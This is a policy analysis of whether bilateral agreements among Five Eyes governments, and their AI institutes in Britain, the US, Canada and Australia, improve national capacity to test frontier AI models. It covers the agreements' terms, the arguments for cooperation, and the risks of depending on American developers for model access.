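# Does bilateral cooperation between Five Eyes governments strengthen national capacity to evaluate frontier AI?

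## The institutes, their agreements and what evaluation capacity means

The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Four of the five members now have a government institute that tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since April 2024 these governments have signed bilateral agreements to do some of that testing and the research behind it together, in the hope that each gets better at it. Gina Raimondo, who signed the earliest agreement as US commerce secretary, predicted in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* that the American and British institutes would "conduct more robust evaluations" because of it. Checking that prediction requires understanding what testing a model involves and what the governments put in writing.

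### Why governments test models, and how

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. AI developers run many evaluations themselves, but governments have reasons to want their own. Developers have products to sell, and they usually know less than security services about what hostile states and criminals are trying to do. The British institute, the oldest of the four, was originally called the AI Safety Institute, and its initial mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

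The surprises ministers have in mind mostly involve misuse. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025), then UK technology secretary, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The US list overlaps with his. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, told the American institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

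Tests vary with the question being asked, but a cyber evaluation shows the usual steps. The evaluators start from a threat, for instance that a model could let someone with little training break into a company's network. They build a task to represent it, such as a simulated network with a few planted weaknesses, and decide beforehand what counts as success. Then they try to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and enough attempts, which is called elicitation. Afterwards they score the runs, compare them with a human expert or an older model, and judge what the score implies outside the test. Most errors probably happen during elicitation. If the model fails to break in, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it clumsy tools and stopped after ten tries, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

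Evaluators test safeguards by attacking the system, which is called red-teaming. They try to get the model to do things its developer trained it to refuse, then list the weaknesses to fix.

A good finding is one that somebody can act on. The British institute, now the AI Security Institute, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models on cyber tasks. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can use this to estimate how long the country has after a hacking ability appears in a company's controlled product before anyone can have it without controls.

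### Four institutes, and a country without one

Michelle Donelan, then the Conservative technology secretary, launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, as she told MPs in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Kyle, her Labour successor, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. The same day, the UK government announced a new team, in partnership with the Home Office, to work on criminal misuse.

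The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). It stayed within NIST, which described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025). Within four months, both the British and US governments had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. This shift probably makes it easier for them to work together on hacking and weapons, but harder on wider social risks.

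Canada's government first announced an institute in its 2024 budget, according to the *Question Period Note* (2024) from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that houses the institute. The government launched it on 12 November 2024. Its announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), cites disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference among the risks. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has kept its name. It is also abbreviated to CAISI, so "US" is added to the American body's abbreviation to distinguish the two.

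Australia was the last to set up an institute, and its government planned to announce it on 25 November 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial papers released under freedom of information law, describes the institute as a branch of the department with four teams. One does hands-on testing; the others track risks, advise agencies and deal with regulators. The institute has no statutory powers and no enforcement role. Officials planned to have in-house testing of frontier models running by 30 April 2026, but in late May the department still described the institute as being set up. It became operational on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the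 risks of AI*, reported that by July Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible, was calling it "a national testing capability". Australia had therefore signed both of its bilateral agreements before its institute opened, which leaves only half a year in which they could have improved the institute's work.

New Zealand has no such institute. In September, Mitchell (2026, *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*) reported that computing and law researchers were asking for a national AI office or institute. The opposition Labour Party then promised an Office of AI. The Otago Daily Times' *Labour pledges online safety regulator, rules for data centres* describes an office that would coordinate policy and develop standards, and does not mention testing models. The November election left neither bloc with a majority, according to the Hindustan Times' *New Zealand Election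 Ends in Deadlock, Turns Outsider Into Kingmaker*.

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that it was using frontier models and working with their providers to understand the cyber risks. This work is useful for advising businesses, but it falls well short of a programme of evaluations. New Zealand also joined the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared concern about frontier AI, in October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued New Zealand's government declaration on joining Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*. It appears to have no bilateral agreement on evaluation with any of the other four Five Eyes countries.

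### What evaluation capacity consists of

Evaluation capacity is a government's ability to produce timely, valid and usable findings about frontier models. It depends on staff, methods, computing power, model access and threat knowledge. When recruiting, the AI Security Institute advertises technical colleagues, computing resources and priority access to top models. Evaluators mostly have to get threat knowledge from elsewhere in government. Australia's AI Safety Institute, for example, works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency.

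Evaluation capacity depends on skilled engineers, access to models and knowledge of threats, and a shortage of any one can make the others less useful. Without pre-deployment access, meaning a developer's permission to test a model before its public release, even excellent engineers can only report on models the public already has. Engineers who have access but don't know the threats may spend a month measuring an ability that no attacker needs.

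Some parts of evaluation capacity are much easier to share than others. An institute can give an ally its test software and keep a copy, although wide circulation raises the chance that the answers end up in a model's training data. An institute that lends staff or computing power goes without them until they are returned. Knowledge about threats is as easy to copy as software, but secrecy rules restrict who can see it. A government often cannot pass on its access to a model, because the developer grants that access to a particular institute on particular terms. A second government may have to ask the developer itself.

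Cooperation meaningfully strengthens this capacity only if a country ends up with better findings than it would have produced alone for the same money. "Better" can mean earlier, more accurate, or more useful to decision-makers. Suppose an institute lends two engineers to a joint test with an ally for six months, and they discover that the institute has been prompting models badly. This counts as a gain from cooperation only if the engineers would have missed the problem had they spent those six months working on the institute's own prompts, for example because it took an outsider with different tools to notice it.

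Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cooperation, so the evidence is always indirect. Useful evidence includes whether a joint exercise found an error that both sides had missed, or whether an institute changed its methods afterwards. A signing ceremony does not show whether capacity improved.

A fair objection to this standard is that a country can meet it by relying on an ally's work. A small institute that reads its ally's results gets better findings with little effort, but may be no more able to test a model by itself the following year. Under the definition above, it counts as stronger for as long as the ally keeps sharing. This matters most for Canada and Australia, whose institutes are younger, and is a reason to ask what capacity would remain if the sharing stopped.

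### What the governments signed

Most of the agreements are memoranda of understanding (MoUs), written statements of intent that normally create no legal obligation. The British and American governments agreed theirs on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists the key elements, and Donelan gave MPs the same list, but the memorandum itself does not appear to be public. A British partnership with Canada followed seven weeks later and is set out in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024).

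In September 2025 the UK and the US signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, and one clause concerns the two institutes. Australia and Canada also published their memorandum in full, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). There seem to be only two short accounts of the UK's memorandum with Australia: the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

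| Agreement | Joint tests | Research | Information | Staff | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US, April 2024 | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | Technical safety research; a shared approach to evaluations | Across all activities, within national law and contracts | "Explore" exchanges | Summary from the UK government |
| UK–Canada, May 2024 | None promised; shared expertise for existing tests | Joint priorities to be chosen; work on societal systems with the US institute | Regular exchange on standards | Measures to ease exchanges and secondments | Statement from the UK government |
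| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 (institute clause) | None promised | Best practices in measurement and standards; understanding of the most advanced models | No separate promise | "Exchanging talent" | Full text from the White House |
| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | None promised; possible joint projects on testing tools | Measurement science, risk mitigation, synthetic content | Technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations; nothing classified | Ease exchanges of talent | Full text from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
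| UK–Australia, May 2026 | None in either account | Ways to measure, test and manage risks | Capabilities, risks and best practices for testing | "Open the door" to exchanges (British account only) | Accounts from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources and the UK government |

Only the 2024 memorandum between London and Washington definitely promises a joint test. The promise is small because the test is of a publicly accessible model, which the two institutes could use without a developer's permission. The later agreements cover tools, best practices and measurement instead. The governments may have preferred to run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the wider group of government AI institutes, or they may not have wanted to commit to a number. The wording on staff is vague in all the agreements, and no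 public version gives a headcount or a date.

The UK's 2024 partnership with Canada went furthest in sharing resources. UK AISI was to share its priority access to the UK AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing power, for joint research with the Canadian institute, which did not yet exist. The two governments already had a separate memorandum on access to computing, the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute*, and said they were working toward one on AI safety.

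It is hard to establish whether the two governments ever signed that safety memorandum. The prime ministers, Mark Carney and Keir Starmer, met in Ottawa on 15 June 2025 (UK government, *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom*, 2025). The Prime Minister of Canada reported "a partnership agreement" between the two institutes, which may be the promised document under another name. In December 2025 ministers signed a memorandum, but it covered digital government and the digital economy. The institutes were only to "continue to collaborate", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025).

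The Technology Prosperity Deal has a different weakness. Its signatories made it operative only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic deal, so a clause about evaluating AI models depended on trade talks, and Washington later suspended the technology deal. It creates no binding obligations and commits neither side to spending. Either government can leave by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. But the two governments wrote that nothing in it alters their existing agreements, so the suspension alone should not have affected the 2024 memorandum between the institutes.

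The memorandum between Australia and Canada can be examined most closely because its full text is public. Its list of joint activities begins with "may include". Paragraph 12 rules out any legally binding rights or obligations, and under paragraph 11 no court or tribunal can hear a dispute. Each side pays its own costs, and neither may expect the other to spend more because of the memorandum. Either can withdraw on six months' notice. An institute with a tight budget could therefore comply fully with the memorandum while doing very little.

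The limits on information matter more for testing. Paragraph 5 does not authorize sharing classified information. The two institutes can exchange test software, results and unclassified analysis, and they expect each other to keep this material confidential. But the details that make a biological or cyber evaluation realistic probably include classified information, which would have to be shared another way, such as through existing intelligence channels. The departments kept the option of making separate arrangements for exchanging information.

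The memorandum's only firm timetable is administrative. The departments were to name the officials in charge within 30 days of its taking effect and write a joint workplan within 180 days. The effective date is slightly unclear. Ayres and Charlton's *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* reports that Charlton signed at the AI summit in India, but the published text carries the names of two officials, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources linked the announcement to Carney's visit to Australia. Counting from publication on 5 March 2026, the workplan was due on 1 September, or sooner if the last signature came before publication. Whether the departments finished it is unclear. They never undertook to publish it, which is a pity because it would show whether they had chosen tests to run and people to run them.

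Of the five parts of capacity, the agreements deal mainly with methods and, to a lesser degree, with staff and threat knowledge. Computing power for the institutes appears only in the 2024 partnership between Britain and Canada. None of the public versions contains a promise of pre-deployment access. The broad undertaking between Britain and the United States to share information is limited by national law and by "contracts", so a confidentiality agreement with a developer could stop one institute from telling the other what it found.

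Only four of the ten possible pairs of Five Eyes countries have a known agreement on AI evaluation, and the UK is a party to three of them. The United States appears to have an agreement only with the UK. When Canada signed digital agreements with the UK, Germany and the European Union in December 2025, The Canadian Press' *Canada wraps up G7 tech ministers' meeting after signing EU, U.K. deals* (2025) noted that no such deal with the United States was announced. Canada also has an agreement with a country outside the Five Eyes. In July 2026 its institute signed a memorandum with its South Korean counterpart, and the terms on exchanging information in Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) closely match those Canada had agreed with Australia four months before. Whatever Canada and Australia receive from US CAISI presumably reaches them informally,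 through the International Network, or through the UK.

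## The case that cooperation strengthens each country's testing

The ministers who signed these agreements mostly justify them by how fast AI is advancing. When Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, signed the memorandum with Australia, he said of the risks that "no country can tackle that alone", according to the UK government. In the Australian government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, Tim Ayres, the industry and science minister, expected the two institutes to "identify risks early", and Charlton spoke of "combining world-class expertise". Donelan told the UK Parliament in 2024 that joint work on methods would leave Britain well placed to evaluate the next generation of models.

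All of these are promises of a result, and none explains why two institutes that talk to each other would find more than two that don't. Officials are also somewhat imprecise about what they agreed. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists shared model access and "expert talent transfers" among the terms, which goes well beyond the published summary of the memorandum.

Canada and Britain have come closer to explaining why cooperation would strengthen testing. In ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* (2024), they expected shared expertise to "bolster" existing tests. When they renewed the partnership in October 2026, they said Canada would contribute its AI research and Britain its experience of testing. According to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), they would also use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting.

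Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, gave the fullest official argument for cooperation in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She reasoned that the institutes should not duplicate one another's work because the world spends far less on AI safety than on AI development. She was talking about the International Network, which most researchers who argue for cooperation also have in mind. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) even treats working in pairs as a limit on what the institutes can achieve.

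The best argument for cooperating in pairs, and for these countries doing so, is that some information is too sensitive to share widely. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by how risky it is to pass on. It places access to unreleased models in the group that the two institutes should keep from the wider Network by default but might share with particular trusted allies. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests that methods for testing national-security risks might best stay among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. The Five Eyes governments have exchanged intelligence for decades.

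Together, these officials and researchers rely on five mechanisms by which cooperation could strengthen a country's testing. Any one could work even if the others failed, so the assumptions behind each one matter.

### Splitting the work

Good evaluators are scarce, and a frontier model needs testing in several fields. A team that spends a year on biological risks will usually get better at testing for them than a team that spends three months. If both are true, two institutes that cover different fields and swap results should each get deeper findings across the same set of fields for about the same money. This is presumably what Donelan meant when she told Reuters, in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2024), that the two countries were "dividing and conquering and really specializing". Kelly had a similar view, and mentioned Canadian research on reducing risks and Singapore's on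 detecting synthetic content. *AI Safety Institutes*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, raises the possibility of dividing the work by region as well as by theme.

The argument also assumes, though ministers don't mention it, that each institute trusts the other enough to stop duplicating its work. That is a lot to ask with biological weapons, because a minister whose institute has no biology team depends on an ally to notice a problem and report it. Coordination also takes staff time, as CSIS pointed out, and could use up much of the time that small teams save. If the division of labour is real, the institutes' teams should grow less alike, and each institute should start citing the other's results in its own assessments. If they still cover the same fields after two years, they have probably divided very little of the work.

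Institutes can also share the work of writing test tasks, which makes scores more precise. Suppose two institutes each write 100 cyber tasks of similar difficulty, and a model solves half of them. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the evaluators had written different tasks. For 100 tasks, it is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 5 percentage points. If the institutes pool their 200 tasks, it falls by about 29%, to about 3.5 points, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

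That gain is modest and arises only if the tasks are comparable. If one institute lets the model work for an hour and the other for five minutes, the pooled score is an average of two different measurements. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the Network's first joint exercise noted that small differences in method can change results. The Network's newer guidance, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises, covers the settings for running a model and the rules for scoring it. Adding tasks also doesn't correct a mistake that both institutes make. If both use clumsy prompts that lower a model's score by ten points, 200 tasks will give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

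### Catching what the other team missed

Some duplication is useful because every team overlooks some flaws, and a second team may catch those the first missed if the two tend to overlook different ones. Raimondo's prediction of more robust evaluations makes most sense if it refers to this benefit. Thurnherr mostly wants institutes to avoid repeating each other's work, but still thinks that several of them should scrutinise some results and methods while the field is young.

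Suppose, again with invented figures, that two teams each miss a given flaw in a model's safeguards 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If they share the same blind spots, both miss it 40% of the time, and the second team adds nothing. Real teams probably fall in between. If r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.16 + 0.24r, or 28% when r is 0.5.

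Cooperation should be compared with what the second team's budget could have bought at home. If doubling the size of one team would cut its misses from 40% to 30%, a foreign partner beats expansion only when r, the correlation between the two teams' misses, is below about 0.58. The case for cooperation is stronger when both institutes were going to test the model anyway, because comparing results afterwards costs little. But they can't get this benefit where they have divided the work, because only one institute tests each area.

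There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of r for any pair of institutes, but r is unlikely to be close to zero for the British and American ones. Both recruited from leading AI labs, and Kelly told CSIS that her institute had used British evaluation suites, many of which UK AISI publishes through Inspect, its open-source testing platform.

This creates some tension in the case for cooperation. Pooling results requires common methods, which the British and the Americans agreed to develop. But the more alike their methods are, the higher r is likely to be. Thurnherr calls the danger a research "monoculture". A sensible compromise would be to agree on the tasks and the scoring, but keep prompts, tools and ideas for attacks separate until both teams have finished. If the checks work, one team should find some flaws that the other missed, and an institute should occasionally correct a result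 that its partner couldn't reproduce. Constant agreement would be weak evidence that the checks work, since teams with the same blind spots also agree.

### Know-how and a quicker start

Evaluators learn a lot that they never write down, such as how to judge whether the model or the test has failed, and how many attempts are enough. If people learn this mainly by working next to someone who already knows it, an institute that sends staff to an ally will gain skills it couldn't have got from the ally's reports. The US Department of Commerce had something like this in mind when it presented exchanges as a way to tap "a collective pool of expertise".

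The argument for secondments rests on the doubtful premise that documents can't convey the knowledge. UK AISI has released an engineering playbook, and the Network's guidance covers how to improve elicitation and debug a test. Each such publication leaves less to learn from a secondment. But what stays unwritten is likely to be the sensitive part. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible among evaluators but, according to UK AISI, makes an exception for sensitive material such as weapons and cyber datasets and techniques for breaking safeguards. Thurnherr also worries that detailed elicitation methods could help an attacker if they leaked. An evaluator can show such material to a trusted colleague in person, which is a better argument for exchanges than any in the ministers' statements.

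For a secondment to strengthen the home institute, the visitor must stay long enough to take part in real tests, with whatever clearance that requires, and then return. The home institute should then be able to elicit more capability from the same models than it could before. If the secondee takes a permanent job abroad, the home institute loses their skills.

New institutes probably gain the most from cooperation. A government that starts from nothing has to find testing software, work out whom to hire and learn how to deal with developers. An older institute has already made mistakes in these areas and can share the lessons with little effort, so the newcomer should run its first useful test sooner. Donelan made this argument about the Americans, telling TIME in 2024 that they could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute, which had $10 million against the British one's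 £100 million. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, said many countries wanted to "learn some of the lessons" from UK AISI. Their interest followed its evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that could exploit security weaknesses.

Thurnherr counts advice on building up an institute among the safest things to share. Much of the help doesn't require an agreement. Anyone can download Inspect, so the Australian institute could have used it from its opening day. The memorandum with Britain can add further help, such as a British engineer who answers questions, but the Australians need enough staff of their own to use the answers. If such advice works, a new institute should publish its first evaluation sooner after opening than the older ones did, and make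 fewer beginner's errors.

UK AISI, the older institute, gives up staff time now and benefits later, when its partner finds something that UK AISI didn't. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a December 2025 release from DSIT, the institute's parent department, interim director Adam Beaumont described supporting partners to develop rigorous tests as the focus of the Network's work. He reasoned that evaluation has to be global because developers build and deploy advanced AI across the world. That may be right over ten years, but it doesn't show that cooperation will improve Britain's own tests next year.

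### One request to developers

The argument about access is that allies who agree on methods and ask together should each get access earlier than they would alone, because they would burden developers less and be harder to turn down. Supporting a government test takes engineers' time and puts trade secrets at risk, and each government with its own rules adds to both. Adan and colleagues expect common procedures to make it easier for companies to work with evaluators in different countries. CSIS described the alternative, in which a company has to prove the same product safe on ten metrics for ten jurisdictions. The governments would also have few companies to ask. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks international governance can concentrate on the five to ten biggest.

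The five countries perhaps came closest to a common request in August 2026, when their interior and security ministers committed to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). The ministers gave secure innovation and cyber security as their reasons, so they may have been thinking of agencies that want to use the models for defence as much as of institutes that want to test them.

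Developers still seem to deal with governments one at a time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* backs shared testing methods but announces separate agreements with US CAISI and UK AISI. The US agreement concentrates on adversarial testing, while the UK one covers high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive situations. This looks more like a division of labour than a common request, whether or not the two governments planned it.

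A joint request for access also depends on developers accepting that governments will share the results, and they may not. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raises the possibility that companies won't want sensitive model data moving freely across several jurisdictions. Adan and colleagues add that a company might be less willing to volunteer for testing if it knows that more governments will see the results. A joint request could therefore reduce access for everyone. The allies also have to want the same thing, which can't be taken for granted after reports in September 2026, recounted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that the White House had asked two developers to withhold new models from British testers. If joint requests worked, we would expect to see a single agreement that names several institutes,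 or a smaller institute starting its tests at the same time as UK AISI.

Adan and colleagues point out that sharing results keeps institutes informed even when only some of them have access to the models. This gives Canada and Australia a fallback if their own institutes don't get access.

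## The case that it adds little or deepens dependence

That fallback works only while the ally has access and is free to share what it finds. Sceptics doubt that either condition will reliably hold, though they disagree about much else. Some British MPs think their government signs agreements instead of making a plan. Other critics fear that cooperation leaves partners dependent on Washington, while officials in Washington think American agencies should see American models before any partner.

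### Agreements as signals

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has come closest to calling agreements of this kind empty. In *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, it described ministers' approach to international science and technology agreements as "opportunistic" and warned of "substituting activity for strategy". Its chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that a proper framework would name priority partners, technologies and intended outcomes, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). The committee looked mainly at health, quantum technology and space, so applying its criticism to the AI institutes is an inference. The inference seems fair, because none of the published agreements commits a government to a number of staff or a sum of money.

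On this view, an institute finds dangerous abilities in AI models because it employs people who know how to look for them, and a memorandum with another government neither pays for those people nor persuades them to join. The money comes from a finance ministry, and the institute still has to recruit them. UK AISI would have most of its engineers even if it had never signed a memorandum, and signing one would not replace them if half of them left.

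The British record gives this view some support. In May 2024, eight weeks after the memorandum with the United States, the science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and asked the next government to keep helping it recruit. The MPs also expressed "major concern" that the institute lacked access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Eight weeks is too short to judge an agreement, but the MPs were clearly looking to recruitment at home. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute's technical staff its most critical asset and credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting top technical people on less than private-sector pay.

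Governments may also value bilateral agreements for the signal they send. Fattahi (2025) argues in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* that the UK government sought the Technology Prosperity Deal partly to show that Britain could still attract American investment after Brexit.

Supporters can reply that diplomacy secures things that money can't. When British testers regained early access to American models in October 2026, Narayan credited conversations between ministers and technology executives. But NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a summit with King Charles III for making those conversations possible, so it is unclear whether the 2024 memorandum helped at all.

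Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar organisations, often with British assistance. A better reply is that, for these younger institutes, money and partners may make each other more useful, since a team of ten can learn more from a foreign institute than an overwhelmed team of two. If so, the sceptics are right that domestic funding comes first, but the agreements are not worthless.

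### A capacity that Washington can withdraw

Cooperation may deepen dependence because most of the leading developers are American. Britain, Canada and Australia can test their models early only if the companies agree and the US government doesn't object. A partner that builds its institute around this access would lose part of its capacity if the access ended. In June 2026 Washington barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models for nearly three weeks, and Onwurah told MPs that this proved "there is actually a kill switch".

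Fattahi calls the dependence asymmetric. Britain has no frontier models of its own, because its best-known AI company, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014, and Washington sees Britain as one partner among many. This imbalance can expose cooperation to disputes that have nothing to do with how well the two institutes test models. The United States halted the Technology Prosperity Deal over Britain's digital services tax, food standards and Online Safety Act. Fattahi thinks the suspension removed the structure that was supposed to deepen cooperation on AI safety but didn't end the cooperation itself.

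In a post quoted by The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The same reasoning should worry Canada and Australia more, because if their institutes learn about American models mainly through UK AISI, they depend on decisions made in two foreign capitals.

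Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to build expertise that doesn't depend on early access. They suggest that it help make Inspect the industry's standard testing platform and set requirements for British firms that would check the models used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify those firms. They also want UK AISI to research ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. An institute could do most of this without access to unreleased models.

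Such an institute would lose some warning time, and how much would depend on how the developer releases the model. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so testers who start on release day would still have some months before anyone could run a comparable model without controls. But they might never see a model that the developer offers only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, also cautions against overrating early access. Its *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that developers concede many of their evaluations are harmless stand-ins for real attacks, and that scores vary with the tools used with the model.

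British ministers accept that they are dependent, but Kendall argued that a country gains leverage by becoming "an indispensable partner", in a speech summarised in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. UK AISI may be the best British example. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks it has more overall capacity than US CAISI, according to The Next Web, so the US would lose something if the two stopped working together. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that its "trusted relationships" still let it test models that are jumps in ability across the industry.

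Onwurah doubts that leverage will be enough. The events of autumn 2026 could support either view. Britain's expertise didn't stop the White House from asking developers to withhold models, but Britain regained access after 17 days.

Britain would depend on American companies' permission to test their models even if it had never signed an agreement with Washington, though sceptics sometimes blame the agreements for this dependence. An agreement deepens the dependence only if it leads a government to neglect the alternatives. The most commonly proposed alternative is a legal right to test.

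### Access by law

In January 2025 the British government promised to put its institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Its support for this then weakened. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) shows that when an MP asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, made no commitment and replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that close collaboration with developers had let the institute test more than 30 models and was "the best way to proceed".

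Ministers now defend voluntary access as a policy, although they had once planned to back it with law. Nothing here shows that cooperation with Washington caused the change.

Pressure for a law has since grown. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, complained that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single AI regulator and notes that existing regulators can't test systems before release. In November a Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

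These critics disagree about who should hold the powers. The campaign group ControlAI would turn UK AISI into the regulator. The business committee wants a separate body that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and block a release, while UK AISI supplies the technical evidence. The European Union's experience favours keeping the regulator separate from the institute. Its AI Office has legal powers to request information and evaluate general-purpose models, but RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. If UK AISI could also punish developers, it might learn less from them informally than it does now.

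A law would also have limited reach. Britain can set conditions for companies that want to sell there, but it has little leverage over a developer that keeps a model in-house or offers it only to Americans. If a British law required access and a US order forbade it, the company would probably keep the model out of Britain rather than break either one. Canada and Australia would face the same problem with smaller markets. A legal right to test therefore looks useful mainly when the company, rather than the White House, is reluctant.

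The government's strongest reply is its count of more than 30 models, though the count doesn't show how much time the testers had or which models they never saw. Narayan has since promised to "legislate wherever necessary". IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found "no new regulatory power" in his plans. Even the business committee wants diplomacy as well as law. It wants ministers to negotiate on model access when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, without letting the talks delay safeguards at home.

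### The American case for going first

US officials have a different objection, about the order of testing. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the United States wants to make sure its own systems are secure before companies share new models with partners, and that it wants the first look "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

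This position is more reasonable than some of the British reaction suggested. A model that can find security flaws will also find them in US government systems, and US agencies want to fix those flaws before more people have access to the model. Each extra tester is another possible source of a leak. If the review is quick, a partner loses little by waiting. If the leading developers were British, the British government would probably ask for the same thing.

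McBride adds a political reason. A British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look to officials in Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues, on the supporters' side, that shutting out allied institutes does nothing for American readiness and weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. The claim about readiness is too strong, since a few weeks' head start on repairs could help if agencies used it. The claim about evidence is harder to dismiss, because if Brundage is right about the two institutes, a rule that puts Americans first makes the stronger team wait while the team with less capacity examines the model alone.

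How long allies have to test a model before release depends on how long the American review takes. According to Chatham House, a June 2026 executive order asked developers to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release. If the American review takes ten of those days, a partner has 20 left, but if it takes all 30, the partner can't start until release day. The two governments could test at the same time, but the Americans would then lose their head start on repairs.

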